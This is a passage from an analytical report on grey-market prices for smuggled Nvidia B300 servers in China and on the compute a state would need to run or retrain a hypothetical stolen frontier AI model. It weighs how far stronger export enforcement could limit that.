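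The US prices and the first two Chinese prices in the table come from industry sources who spoke to Reuters for a report that The Standard carried in April. The June price is from the *Financial Times*, via Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The October price comes from *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), and the price for 9 November comes from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The last row gives the *Washington Post*'s price quotes from Shenzhen, and Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports the upper figure.

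| Date | Price in China | US price | China price ÷ US price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | 82% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $550,000 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 360% |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 5.1 | 410% |
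| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $550,000 | 5.5 to 6.2 | 445% to 520% |

The US price is uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives just under $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the server, which would make the June ratio about 2.8. If the US price is between $500,000 and $600,000, the late November ratio is between 5.0 and 6.8.

The later rows probably exaggerate the rise, because the October price is for immediate delivery and the November prices may be too. A contract dated 8 September, which 财经杂志 saw, priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks. Servers for immediate delivery cost more than 15 million yuan that month. The contract price is 2.8 times the US price, and the immediate-delivery price is 4.1 times the US price.

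The price for later delivery may also have been fairly stable. The September contract price was higher than the 9.06 million yuan a trader quoted in early August, but it included tax. If the August quote did not, China's 13% value-added tax accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Spot prices are so high partly because sellers break their contracts. A seller who had promised a server for 7 million yuan, but could sell it for 13 million at delivery, could pay the buyer a 30% penalty and still be 3.9 million better off. One broker said that all the earlier spot stock had come from broken contracts. If so, the spot price reflects a small number of machines and some desperate buyers. The contract price may understate what a server is worth, since buyers know that it may never arrive.

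Rents in China rose less. The highest rent Reuters heard of in April was 190,000 yuan a month for a server, or about $4.65 per chip-hour, close to the American rent five months earlier. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would pay for itself in 37 months, not counting electricity, and one bought for 17 million yuan would take 89 months. Unless Chinese rents more than doubled by October, some buyers that month were counting on reselling their servers for more than they paid.

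### What drove each jump

Reuters' sources said that prices had been climbing since early 2026 and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. They linked the scarcity to the Supermicro arrests in March. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the surge directly to the arrests, but it relies on the same sources. The purchases that prosecutors attribute to the alleged scheme all date from 2024 and 2025, so the arrests probably did more to frighten other sellers than to remove an active supplier. The late 2025 price is an unreliable baseline because the B300 had only started shipping in September.

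China's block on H200 imports also pushed buyers towards smuggled chips, according to Reuters and the *Financial Times*. But the block doesn't explain why the price of a B300 server nearly doubled between June and September, even though Beijing loosened the block in August (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*). The legal H200 shipments were probably too small to relieve the shortage.

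That summer price rise is the largest in the series, and it coincides with the searches, detentions and charges in the Keelung case. Distributors and salespeople who had been willing to ignore signs of smuggling would have had good reason to stop. But speculators were also rushing into the Shenzhen market in those months, and the June price may not have been for immediate delivery, so the true rise could be smaller.

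The November rule came too late to explain much of the price increase. One week before BIS announced it, the price was already $2.8 million. Even if the rule caused all of the later increase, it would account for 8% to 21% of the total rise since late 2025.

The rule's effect is clearer in rents. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that B300 rents have risen by nearly 10% in China since mid-November and fallen by about 7% in America since the end of October. Some of the American fall may have come before the rule, but worldwide demand could not push the rent of the same chip up in one country and down in the other. However, the rule mainly targeted remote access. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have to rent them at home, which raises Chinese rents even if smugglers bring in as many chips as before.

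The *Financial Times* reported better evidence about smuggling in June, when it found that rents for AI chips in China had risen to at least American levels. Tom's Hardware says Chinese rents had been lower because smuggled chips were plentiful. The discount disappeared five months before the remote-access rule, so the rule can't have caused the change, though rising Chinese demand could have.

Buyers' accounts are also worth considering, since sellers gain from talk of scarcity. One investor told 财经杂志 that she and her partners had equipped a data centre in Guizhou with Nvidia machines, including B300s, before prices rose sharply, and that she now has to beg for stock.

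From late 2025 to October, the price in yuan rose to 4.25 times its starting level. If the 70% increase in American rents measures worldwide scarcity, that scarcity accounts for roughly a factor of 1.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 that is particular to China. This remaining factor combines the effects of the smuggling crackdown, Chinese demand, the import block and speculation, which the available data don't allow us to separate.

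### Sold out, on sale and in surplus

Reports from late November and early December seem to contradict one another. The *Washington Post* found vendors in Shenzhen openly offering B300 servers. Resellers there told the *South China Morning Post* that B300s had sold out and that buyers were having to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that sellers were offering thousands of extra B300s after the November rule.

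The surplus chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says Chinese firms dominate that market in Southeast Asia and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Owners who lost those customers now want American tenants or buyers for the hardware. An effective barrier would produce both this glut outside China and the shortage inside it.

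But an offer in Shenzhen doesn't mean the vendor has a server. The November quotes came without verified hardware. 财经杂志 describes a broker who went to a hotel where the owners of B300s were supposedly staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, all brokers like him. If each one advertises the same rumoured machine, a visitor will find many offers even when there is nothing to buy. A vendor may also advertise B300s to attract customers for older chips.

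Some of the servers on offer are real, though. Another broker told the magazine that on 3 September he counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than a dozen H200 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses. This is one man's account of a few machines, but it suggests that the trade was still running six months after the Supermicro arrests. Not all the chips stay in China. One Shenzhen vendor told the *Post* that he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

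The surplus chips abroad could still end up in China. Their owners face empty data centres and falling rents. A thousand B300 chips would fill 125 servers, each of which might sell in China for more than $2 million above the US price.

### Do high prices attract new smugglers?

Higher prices make it worth taking more risk. If a smuggler pays the American price for every server and sells those that get through at the Chinese price, the trade breaks even when officials seize a share equal to 1 − (US price ÷ China price). That break-even share was 12% in late 2025, 45% at April's prices and 78% at October's spot price. These figures leave out transport, brokers' fees and the risk of prison.

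In the Keelung case, Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43%. A smuggler who lost that share would have made a heavy loss at late 2025 prices, roughly broken even in April, and made a large profit at October's spot price. A crackdown that raises prices therefore needs to catch a growing share of shipments to keep deterring smugglers, unless fear of prison is enough to deter them.

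New sellers have entered the trade, including restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners, according to 财经杂志. One broker had been to prison for bringing in leopard cubs from Macau. Most of the newcomers seem to add nothing to supply. The man at the hotel had worked for two months without a sale. The broker who had counted servers in Hong Kong lost a deal for four AMD machines when the payment failed, and asked the reporter for a 500 yuan loan.

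The companies outside China that buy the servers make most of the money, according to the magazine, and their part of the trade is much harder to enter. One trader put the minimum order at 128 servers, which would cost about $70 million at the American price. The buyer also needs a story about the end user that a manufacturer will accept. But even at September's contract price, such an order would bring in roughly $100 million more than it cost, after Chinese tax and before other expenses. That could tempt people who already have the capital. It is unknown how many have tried, and a successful newcomer would leave no public trace for some time.

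### Where the demand went

Buyers who couldn't get B300s turned to older and weaker chips. The price of an eight-chip A100 server, a 2020 design, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Traders also reported demand for gaming cards that can be modified to run AI models.

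This year's arrests can hardly have reduced the stock of A100s already in China, much of which arrived legally before October 2022, so the A100's price tripled because demand rose. Buyers either couldn't find newer chips or needed more chips of every kind.

Prices per unit of computing power point towards the first explanation. In late 2025 an A100 server cost about 80,000 yuan per H100e and a B300 server about 200,000, if a B300 is counted as equal to a B200. By June the A100 server cost 240,000 yuan per H100e and the B300 server 400,000. The B300 server had gone from 2.5 times as expensive as the A100 server per unit of computing power to 1.7 times, as would happen if buyers who couldn't get more powerful servers bought less powerful ones instead.

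The evidence that smugglers changed their routes is weaker. The broker from the Hong Kong warehouses says he moved one B300 server from Japan to China in March and another in April, around the time of the Supermicro arrests. But the Keelung defendants also allegedly used Japan, and both accounts could describe an old route that has only recently become known. The failed AMD deal suggests that some buyers switched suppliers, since US rules restrict the AMD machines too.

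The shift from owning chips to renting them was probably larger. Reuters' sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions. Renting abroad let them use the same chips without smuggling, until Nvidia and then BIS restricted it. According to Downing, by 9 November Nvidia was already requiring overseas partners to reserve 51% of their business for non-Chinese customers.

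Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have since begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by 方. Huawei's 950PR, launched in March, is the main candidate for running models, but its output was still limited in June.

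## How much computing power does it take to run a stolen model?

A shortage of smuggled chips would hold back a state with a stolen AI model only if it needed more chips than it already had. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, or weights, could run for a small team on about 50 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Using it to run 50,000 agents around the clock would take about 5,400 chips, and running a public service with 300 million daily users would take about 56,000. Any of these figures could be off by a factor of three or four.

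The case is hypothetical, because as of early December 2026 nobody had publicly established that a state had stolen the weights of a leading American model. In September, US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights.

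Theft is still plausible. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 keeps out criminals but not skilled government hackers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report excluded state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws from the scope of its safeguards.

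### Fitting the model into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, its weights have to be in the chips' fast memory. The space they take up is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Most leading labs keep the size of their models secret. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Elon Musk posted in April that his company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters (Basenor, *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*, 2026). So 10 trillion is a reasonable size for a very large model.

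The model also needs memory to store intermediate results for the text that each user or agent is working on, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new word. The table includes extra memory for this equal to a quarter of the size of the weights, which is enough for light use. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, an H200 has 141 GB and an H100 has 80 GB.

| Bytes per parameter | Weights | With a quarter added | B300s | H200s | H100s |
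|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 TB | 25 TB | 87 | 178 | 313 |
| 1 | 10 TB | 12.5 TB | 44 | 89 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 5 TB | 6.25 TB | 22 | 45 | 79 |

At one byte per parameter, the model fits in six eight-chip B300 servers. The 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case could hold 12 copies. Shenzhen vendors were asking $3 million or more per server in late November. Even at that price, six servers would cost about $20 million, which a state could easily afford.

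### Keeping up with demand

Beyond that minimum, the number of chips depends on how much text the model has to process:

chips = tokens demanded per second ÷ tokens per second per chip

A group of chips handles many requests at once and reads the weights from memory once for the whole batch, so 50,000 agents don't need 50,000 copies of the weights. But larger batches make each user wait longer. In an example from the research firm SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

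The best public account of a large AI service comes from DeepSeek and covers 24 hours in late February 2025. The company used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, in servers of eight, and 2,224 at the peak. The chips processed 608 billion tokens of input, reusing stored results for 56% of them, and produced 168 billion tokens of output, according to a repost of the account, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

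DeepSeek's *open infra index* also gives speeds of 73,700 input tokens per second for each server that processes prompts and 14,800 output tokens per second for each server that generates answers. At those speeds, the day's input would have occupied 95.5 servers and its output 131.4. The total of 226.9 is almost exactly the reported average, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

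DeepSeek's model was much smaller than the hypothetical one. It had 671 billion parameters and used only 37 billion for each token, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). This design, called a mixture of experts, is now common. All the weights have to be in memory, but the amount of arithmetic depends on how many are active.

### Faster chips and heavier use

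Chips have become much faster since then. Nvidia says that in a 2026 industry benchmark, 288 B300s in its GB300 racks ran DeepSeek's R1 model at 2.7 million tokens per second. That is about 9,400 per chip, five times the 1,850 output tokens per second that DeepSeek got from each H800 used to generate answers. The test conditions differ, so the ratio is approximate.

Huawei's chips can do this work too. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 output tokens per second per chip on the same model, more than DeepSeek got from an H800.

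AI agents have increased the number of tokens that models process. SemiAnalysis collected 8,271 coding sessions that used 613 billion tokens, or about 74 million each. DeepSeek's service processed 776 billion in the one day it reported. But the coding agents mostly reread the same files and history, so stored results covered 99% of their input. Only about 6 billion input tokens needed fresh processing, compared with 266 billion for DeepSeek. Reusing stored results still takes memory and some computation, but much less than processing the input again.

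Raw token counts therefore exaggerate how many chips agents need. A better measure is how many agents a chip can run at once. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by replaying recorded coding sessions, including the pauses while the agent waits for other software. It first tested with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Nvidia reports that at the slowest of three service speeds, a B300 in a GB300 rack ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4.

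Part of that 41-fold gap comes from software. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while the testers configured the H200s and warned that those might have more room for improvement. Even so, the H100-equivalent (H100e) is a poor unit for this kind of work, because it counts a B300 as about 2.5 times an H200, and the real advantage in running agents is probably much larger. Estimates in H100e therefore understate how useful a smuggled B300 is to a state running a stolen model.

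### Three levels of use

If a 10-trillion-parameter model uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, each token takes 6.25 times as much computation, and a B300 can run about 9 agents instead of 57.5.

Better software could raise the number of agents each B300 can run. Nvidia (2026) reports that the same GB300 hardware produced up to 2.7 times more tokens after six months of software work. The number would be lower if the model used a larger share of its parameters. A comment on the blog post *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at about one in eight for GPT-4 and one in thirty for the open model Kimi K2. This is informed speculation, but it suggests that the model could need about four times as much computation. These two adjustments give a range of roughly 2 to 25 agents per B300.

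| Use | Assumed demand | B300s | Range | Central figure in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state team | 500 agents at once | 54 | 22 to 220 | 135 |
| Large agent workforce | 50,000 agents, day and night | 5,400 | 2,000 to 22,000 | 14,000 |
| Mass public service | 300 million people using 20,000 tokens each a day | 56,000 | 21,000 to 220,000 | 140,000 |

The ranges cover software and model design, but not the assumed demand, which could also be wrong.

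A small team of fifty people doing research or cyber operations, with ten agents each, would need seven B300 servers. Running the model takes at least 22 chips, because one copy won't fit in the memory of fewer, even at half a byte per parameter. The team could also use older chips. It would need about 270 H200s if each did a fifth as much work as a B300, or about 2,200 at the 41-fold gap.

Fifty thousand agents working without a break put in as many hours as 210,000 people working 40-hour weeks. They would need about 680 servers, which would cost around $370 million at the American price of $550,000 each. At $3 million each, the servers would cost about $2 billion, and Shenzhen's dealers probably couldn't supply that many.

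Huawei chips are an alternative at this level. Cunningham estimates that it takes three to five of them to match one B300 when serving a model, so the same workforce would need 16,000 to 27,000. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000.

A public service for 300 million people would process 6 trillion tokens a day if each person used 20,000, enough for a few conversations. Cunningham puts current demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day. For ordinary prompts, a B300 processes about 9,500 tokens per second on V4 Pro, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · Chip 对比*. Dividing by 6.25 to account for the larger model gives about 1,500 tokens per second, so the service would need 46,000 chips on average. DeepSeek's peak demand is 23% above its average, and adding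 the same margin for busy hours brings the total to 56,000 chips.

DeepSeek's 2025 figures provide a rough check. Its H800s averaged about 4,950 tokens per second each, counting input and output. If the computation per token grows in proportion to model size, that rate falls to about 330 for a model with 10 trillion parameters, and processing 6 trillion tokens a day would take about 210,000 H800s on average. The newer benchmark implies 114,000 H100e before the allowance for busy hours. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is reassuring given the changes in chips and software since then.

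A service that ran agents for all its users could need far more. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, according to PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), or about 103 trillion a day. Running the invented model at that volume would take about 790,000 B300s for ordinary prompts, or about 110,000 for coding sessions that mostly reused stored results. The lower estimate is based on the 67,911 tokens per second per chip that SemiAnalysis measured for V4 Pro. Google probably handles much of its own volume with smaller models.

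### What could change these numbers

The number of chips needed depends heavily on speed. In the same SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed for each agent from 78 to 170 tokens per second cut a B300's total to 8,828, about an eighth of what it was at the slower speed. Research agents can work slowly overnight, but a team in the middle of a cyber operation might want quick replies, and would then need several times as many chips.

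It is also hard to predict how many tokens an agent will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, and that two runs of the same task could differ by a factor of 30. The longest runs were not more accurate, so a state short of chips could free up many of them by stopping agents that run too long.

Compressing a model saves memory and time but can make it less accurate. SemiAnalysis calculates that going from 8 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the weights that chips must read for each token from 42 GB to 21 GB for the open model GLM-5. The benchmarks behind the table already use 4-bit numbers for much of the work, so a thief shouldn't expect compression to halve the chip counts again.

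A stolen model may also have been designed for different hardware, such as Google's own chips. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, for example, struggle to run Kimi K3, partly because the model is so large and partly because nobody has written the specialised software it needs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. A thief who had the weights but not the lab's serving software would have to write their own or adapt an open program.

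Writing the software to run a stolen model efficiently would probably cause a delay of weeks or months. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in performance within 26 days of that model's release, but the model was public and many engineers were working on it. A state would have fewer people it could trust with a stolen model, although the model could help write the software once it was running, even slowly.

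### Training the model further

Small changes to a stolen model take little computing power. The usual estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If the invented model used the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3, about 370 billion would be active. Training it on a billion tokens, enough to teach it a narrow skill, would then take about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Cunningham's figures imply that a B300 can do almost 10²⁰ training operations a day, so the small team's 54 chips could finish in about half a day.

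The team would have to train only a small set of added weights. Updating every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 160 TB for this model, which would fill the memory of more than 550 B300s.

Updating the model with a large body of new text would take much more computing power. Training on five trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 116,000 chip-days. The 5,400 chips in the second level of use could do that in about three weeks, but they couldn't run any agents during that time. Failures and slow links between servers would make the training take longer.

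Huawei's chips are also much weaker at training. Cunningham estimates that one B300 does the training work of eight to ten Huawei chips, about twice the gap in serving. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips would need two months or more for the same job. They are better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, because most of the work is generating the attempts, which is the same kind of computation as serving.

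Training a successor from scratch takes the most computing power. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would occupy 50,000 B300s for about five days, and that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. Developing such a model would then take at least 1.25 million chip-days, or about 230 days on 5,400 chips, and it would be little more than a quarter the size of the stolen one. A state with that many chips could run a stolen model on a large scale, but it would struggle to keep up with the lab that made the model.

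## Could stronger enforcement deny a determined state enough computing power?

Stronger enforcement probably couldn't stop a determined state from getting enough computing power to run the model. There were roughly 1.9 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, and there may be about 3.6 million at the end of 2026. A 90% cut in smuggling throughout 2026 would have reduced the 2026 total by an eighth, and the hypothetical public service for 300 million people would need less than 5% of the remainder. Stronger enforcement is more likely to limit larger projects, such as training a successor to the model or giving every citizen an AI agent.

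### How much of China's computing power came from smugglers?

Epoch AI says the alleged cases in its database, nearly 300,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies 4 × 300,000, or 1.2 million H100e, from legal and domestic sources. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled gives 1.86 million, of which 35% was smuggled. The share changes a lot across Epoch AI's 90% interval:

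| Smuggled by end of 2025 | Legal and domestic | Total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.2 million | 1.49 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.2 million | 1.86 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

ChinaTalk reaches nearly the same total, 1.82 million H100e, but splits it differently. It counts 460,000 from legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese chips (700,000 of them from Huawei) and 452,000, a quarter of the total, from smuggled chips.

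Chinese figures make a total of one to two million H100 equivalents believable, but they are little help in estimating the smuggled share. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites official data that put the country's AI computing power at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations, and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 by the end of the year. An H100 does about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits, so IDC's figure equals about 1.05 million H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100s if that figure also uses 16-bit operations. It is unclear whether either count includes smuggled chips.

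ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also use the equivalent of about a million H100s in data centres abroad. But a thief would hesitate to load stolen model weights there, and the November rule now restricts such rentals.

### What 2026 added

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's study of the company's production. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), almost twice what smugglers brought into China in 2025.

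The best evidence on other Chinese makers is IDC's count of 2,008,000 accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of a Reuters report, attributes 572,000 to Huawei and 678,000 to Nvidia. That leaves 758,000, presumably most of them from smaller Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's data, those companies' chips average 0.17 H100e, so a full year at the same pace would add about 260,000 H100e. This estimate could be too low if their newer chips are faster. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 chips this year, though Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that factory capacity and memory could hold it back.

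The Nvidia number is puzzling, because the company had sold almost no H200s to China by June. AdValorem says the data contain no B200s or B300s, so the chips may be slower cards that need no licence. The table leaves them out, but if they are as fast as an H20, they would add about 100,000 H100e.

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal and domestic chips to end of 2025 | 1,200,000 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 |
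| Other Chinese makers, 2026 | 260,000 |
| Licensed H200s, 2026 | about 100,000 |
| Smuggled to end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Smuggled in 2026, if the flow matched 2025 | 480,000 |
| Total | 3,580,000 |

Nobody knows the smuggling figure for 2026. The smuggled share of the stock would fall to 21% if smugglers brought in nothing that year, and would be 32% if they matched 2025. The total is also slightly too high, because it includes chips that will leave the factory in December and doesn't subtract any that have broken down.

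AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that a further 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. That is more computing power than smugglers bring in over a year. But at $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, so the count may be too high, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded many of the chips as sold.

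The licences could cover that many. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Washington has approved ten Chinese buyers, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowances at up to 100,000 chips per buyer. If the stockpile is real, Beijing could add more computing power with one decision than smugglers did in all of 2025, and better policing of smugglers would not affect that.

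### What a cut would remove

Suppose enforcement had reduced smuggling throughout 2026, starting from the 2025 flow of 480,000 H100e.

| Cut in smuggling | Removed in a year | Share of end-2025 stock | Share of end-2026 stock | Left at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120,000 H100e | 6% | 3% | 3.46 million |
| 50% | 240,000 | 13% | 7% | 3.34 million |
| 90% | 432,000 | 23% | 12% | 3.15 million |

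The next table compares the three levels of use with the stock left after the 90% cut. The high case takes the top of each range.

| Use of the stolen model | Central need | Share of remaining stock | High case | Share of remaining stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state team | 135 H100e | 0.004% | 550 | 0.02% |
| 50,000 agents | 14,000 | 0.4% | 55,000 | 1.7% |
| Public service for 300 million | 140,000 | 4% | 550,000 | 17% |

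The H100e understates how well a B300 serves a model, so a comparison of actual chips is a useful check on the result. Cunningham estimated that three to five Huawei chips do the serving work of one B300. Epoch AI's specifications roughly support this. Generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory, and a B300 reads 8 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 1.6 for the 950PR. On this measure, one B300 equals two 950DTs or five 950PRs.

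At three to five Huawei chips per B300, the public service would need 170,000 to 280,000 chips, or 11% to 19% of Huawei's 2026 output. The 50,000 agents would need less than 2%. In the high case, the public service would need 44% to 73% of a year's output, which a government could secure only by leaving far fewer chips for everyone else.

The state also has the Blackwell chips that smugglers have already delivered, which future enforcement can't take back. By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 140,000 arrived in 2025, two and a half times as many as the public service needs. The low end of Epoch AI's range is about 55,000, which would still be almost exactly enough. Stronger enforcement would also start late, since location checks under the Chip Security Act might not begin until December 2027.

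### What a state can do that a company cannot

A government, unlike a company, can take chips that are already in the country instead of buying or renting them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If all its chips were Ascend 910Cs, there would be about 105,000 of them, enough to run the 50,000 agents at least four times over, or to cover roughly half of the public service.

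Much of what this requires already exists. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state project to build and connect data centres across China, which had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres by 2023. State-owned China Telecom reportedly has B300s in its own network, so an official who wanted 54 of them for a secret team would not need to have them smuggled in.

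The state can also give one model priority over all others for computing power. A private laboratory has to divide its chips between customers and research, and it cannot make its rivals wait.

Price matters less to a government too. A thousand B300 servers hold 8,000 chips, equal to about 20,000 H100e, which is more computing power than the 50,000 agents need. The servers would cost $550 million at the American price and $3 billion to $3.4 billion at the prices Shenzhen vendors quoted in late November. The extra $2.5 billion or more is a lot for a start-up, but the full Shenzhen price is about half of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger cost.

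State buyers already pay more than the legal price. On 21 October a state university in Xi'an listed a purchase of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $64,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is two and a half times what licensed chips seem to cost. The record does not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from.

The market is so thin that a buyer looking for a thousand servers might not find them at any price. Smuggled chips are also poor value at the moment. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, while a B300 in a $3 million server costs $375,000 and reads memory only twice as fast. Per dollar, the 950DT offers about nine times the memory speed. A government that can get enough 950DTs has little reason to buy smuggled chips in Shenzhen, although Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs this year.

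Legal risk deters a ministry less than it deters Tencent or Alibaba, which have foreign investors and overseas businesses to lose. A government that has already stolen a model would probably be willing to violate export controls too.

### The case for stronger enforcement

Most supporters of tighter controls focus on China's total computing power, and few discuss a stolen model. Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that smuggling significantly undermined US efforts to limit China's access to advanced AI. McGuire wants stronger enforcement to preserve the American lead. The first table of cuts gives more support to the aim of slowing a whole industry than to stopping one thief. A 90% cut in smuggling would have removed 12% of the country's computing power in a single year.

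IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese factories can't make up for lost foreign chips, because Huawei's output will fall well short of demand even at its peak. Each foreign chip therefore adds to China's total instead of replacing a Chinese one. IFP was writing about legal sales of Hopper chips, but the argument applies equally to smuggled ones.

Stronger enforcement would hurt training most. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

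A 90% cut in smuggling at 2025 levels would keep out about 126,000 Blackwells. Over a year, those chips would provide 46 million chip-days, enough to develop a model like Kimi K3 more than 30 times. A state without them could still run a stolen model, but it would become outdated as American labs released new ones. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

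Smuggled Blackwells also use less electricity, drawing about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e in a server, compared with about 2.1 for Horinger's equipment. Running the public service on chips like Horinger's would take roughly 300 megawatts. That would be expensive, but Epoch AI expects Horinger alone to have 351 megawatts by early 2028.

Trouble with repairs might not deny the state enough computing power, because smuggled chips could replace those that fail. Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, as Tom's Hardware reported, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can fix faults in large clusters. If a tenth of the chips failed for good each year, the public service would lose 5,600 of its 56,000 B300s. Even after a 90% cut in smuggling, about 14,000 Blackwells would still arrive each year. The state could replace its losses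 if it had first claim on them, and private companies would get the rest.

The best argument for enforcement against a determined state is that it makes requisitioning chips more harmful to the country's own AI developers. The 50,000 agents would require at least 16,000 Huawei chips, the same number that DeepSeek's founder said his whole company had been allocated. China's developers are already short of chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. The fewer chips the country has, the more each one taken for a stolen model slows the companies that Beijing is counting on to build its own models. Even if the state could still take all the chips it wanted, this harm might lead it to limit itself to a smaller deployment.

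### The case that enforcement comes too late

Small uses are almost impossible to stop. The team of fifty people needs 54 B300s. Even if officials stopped 99.9% of the 2025 flow, about 280 chips would still get through in a year, five times what the team needs. The team could also use chips already in China.

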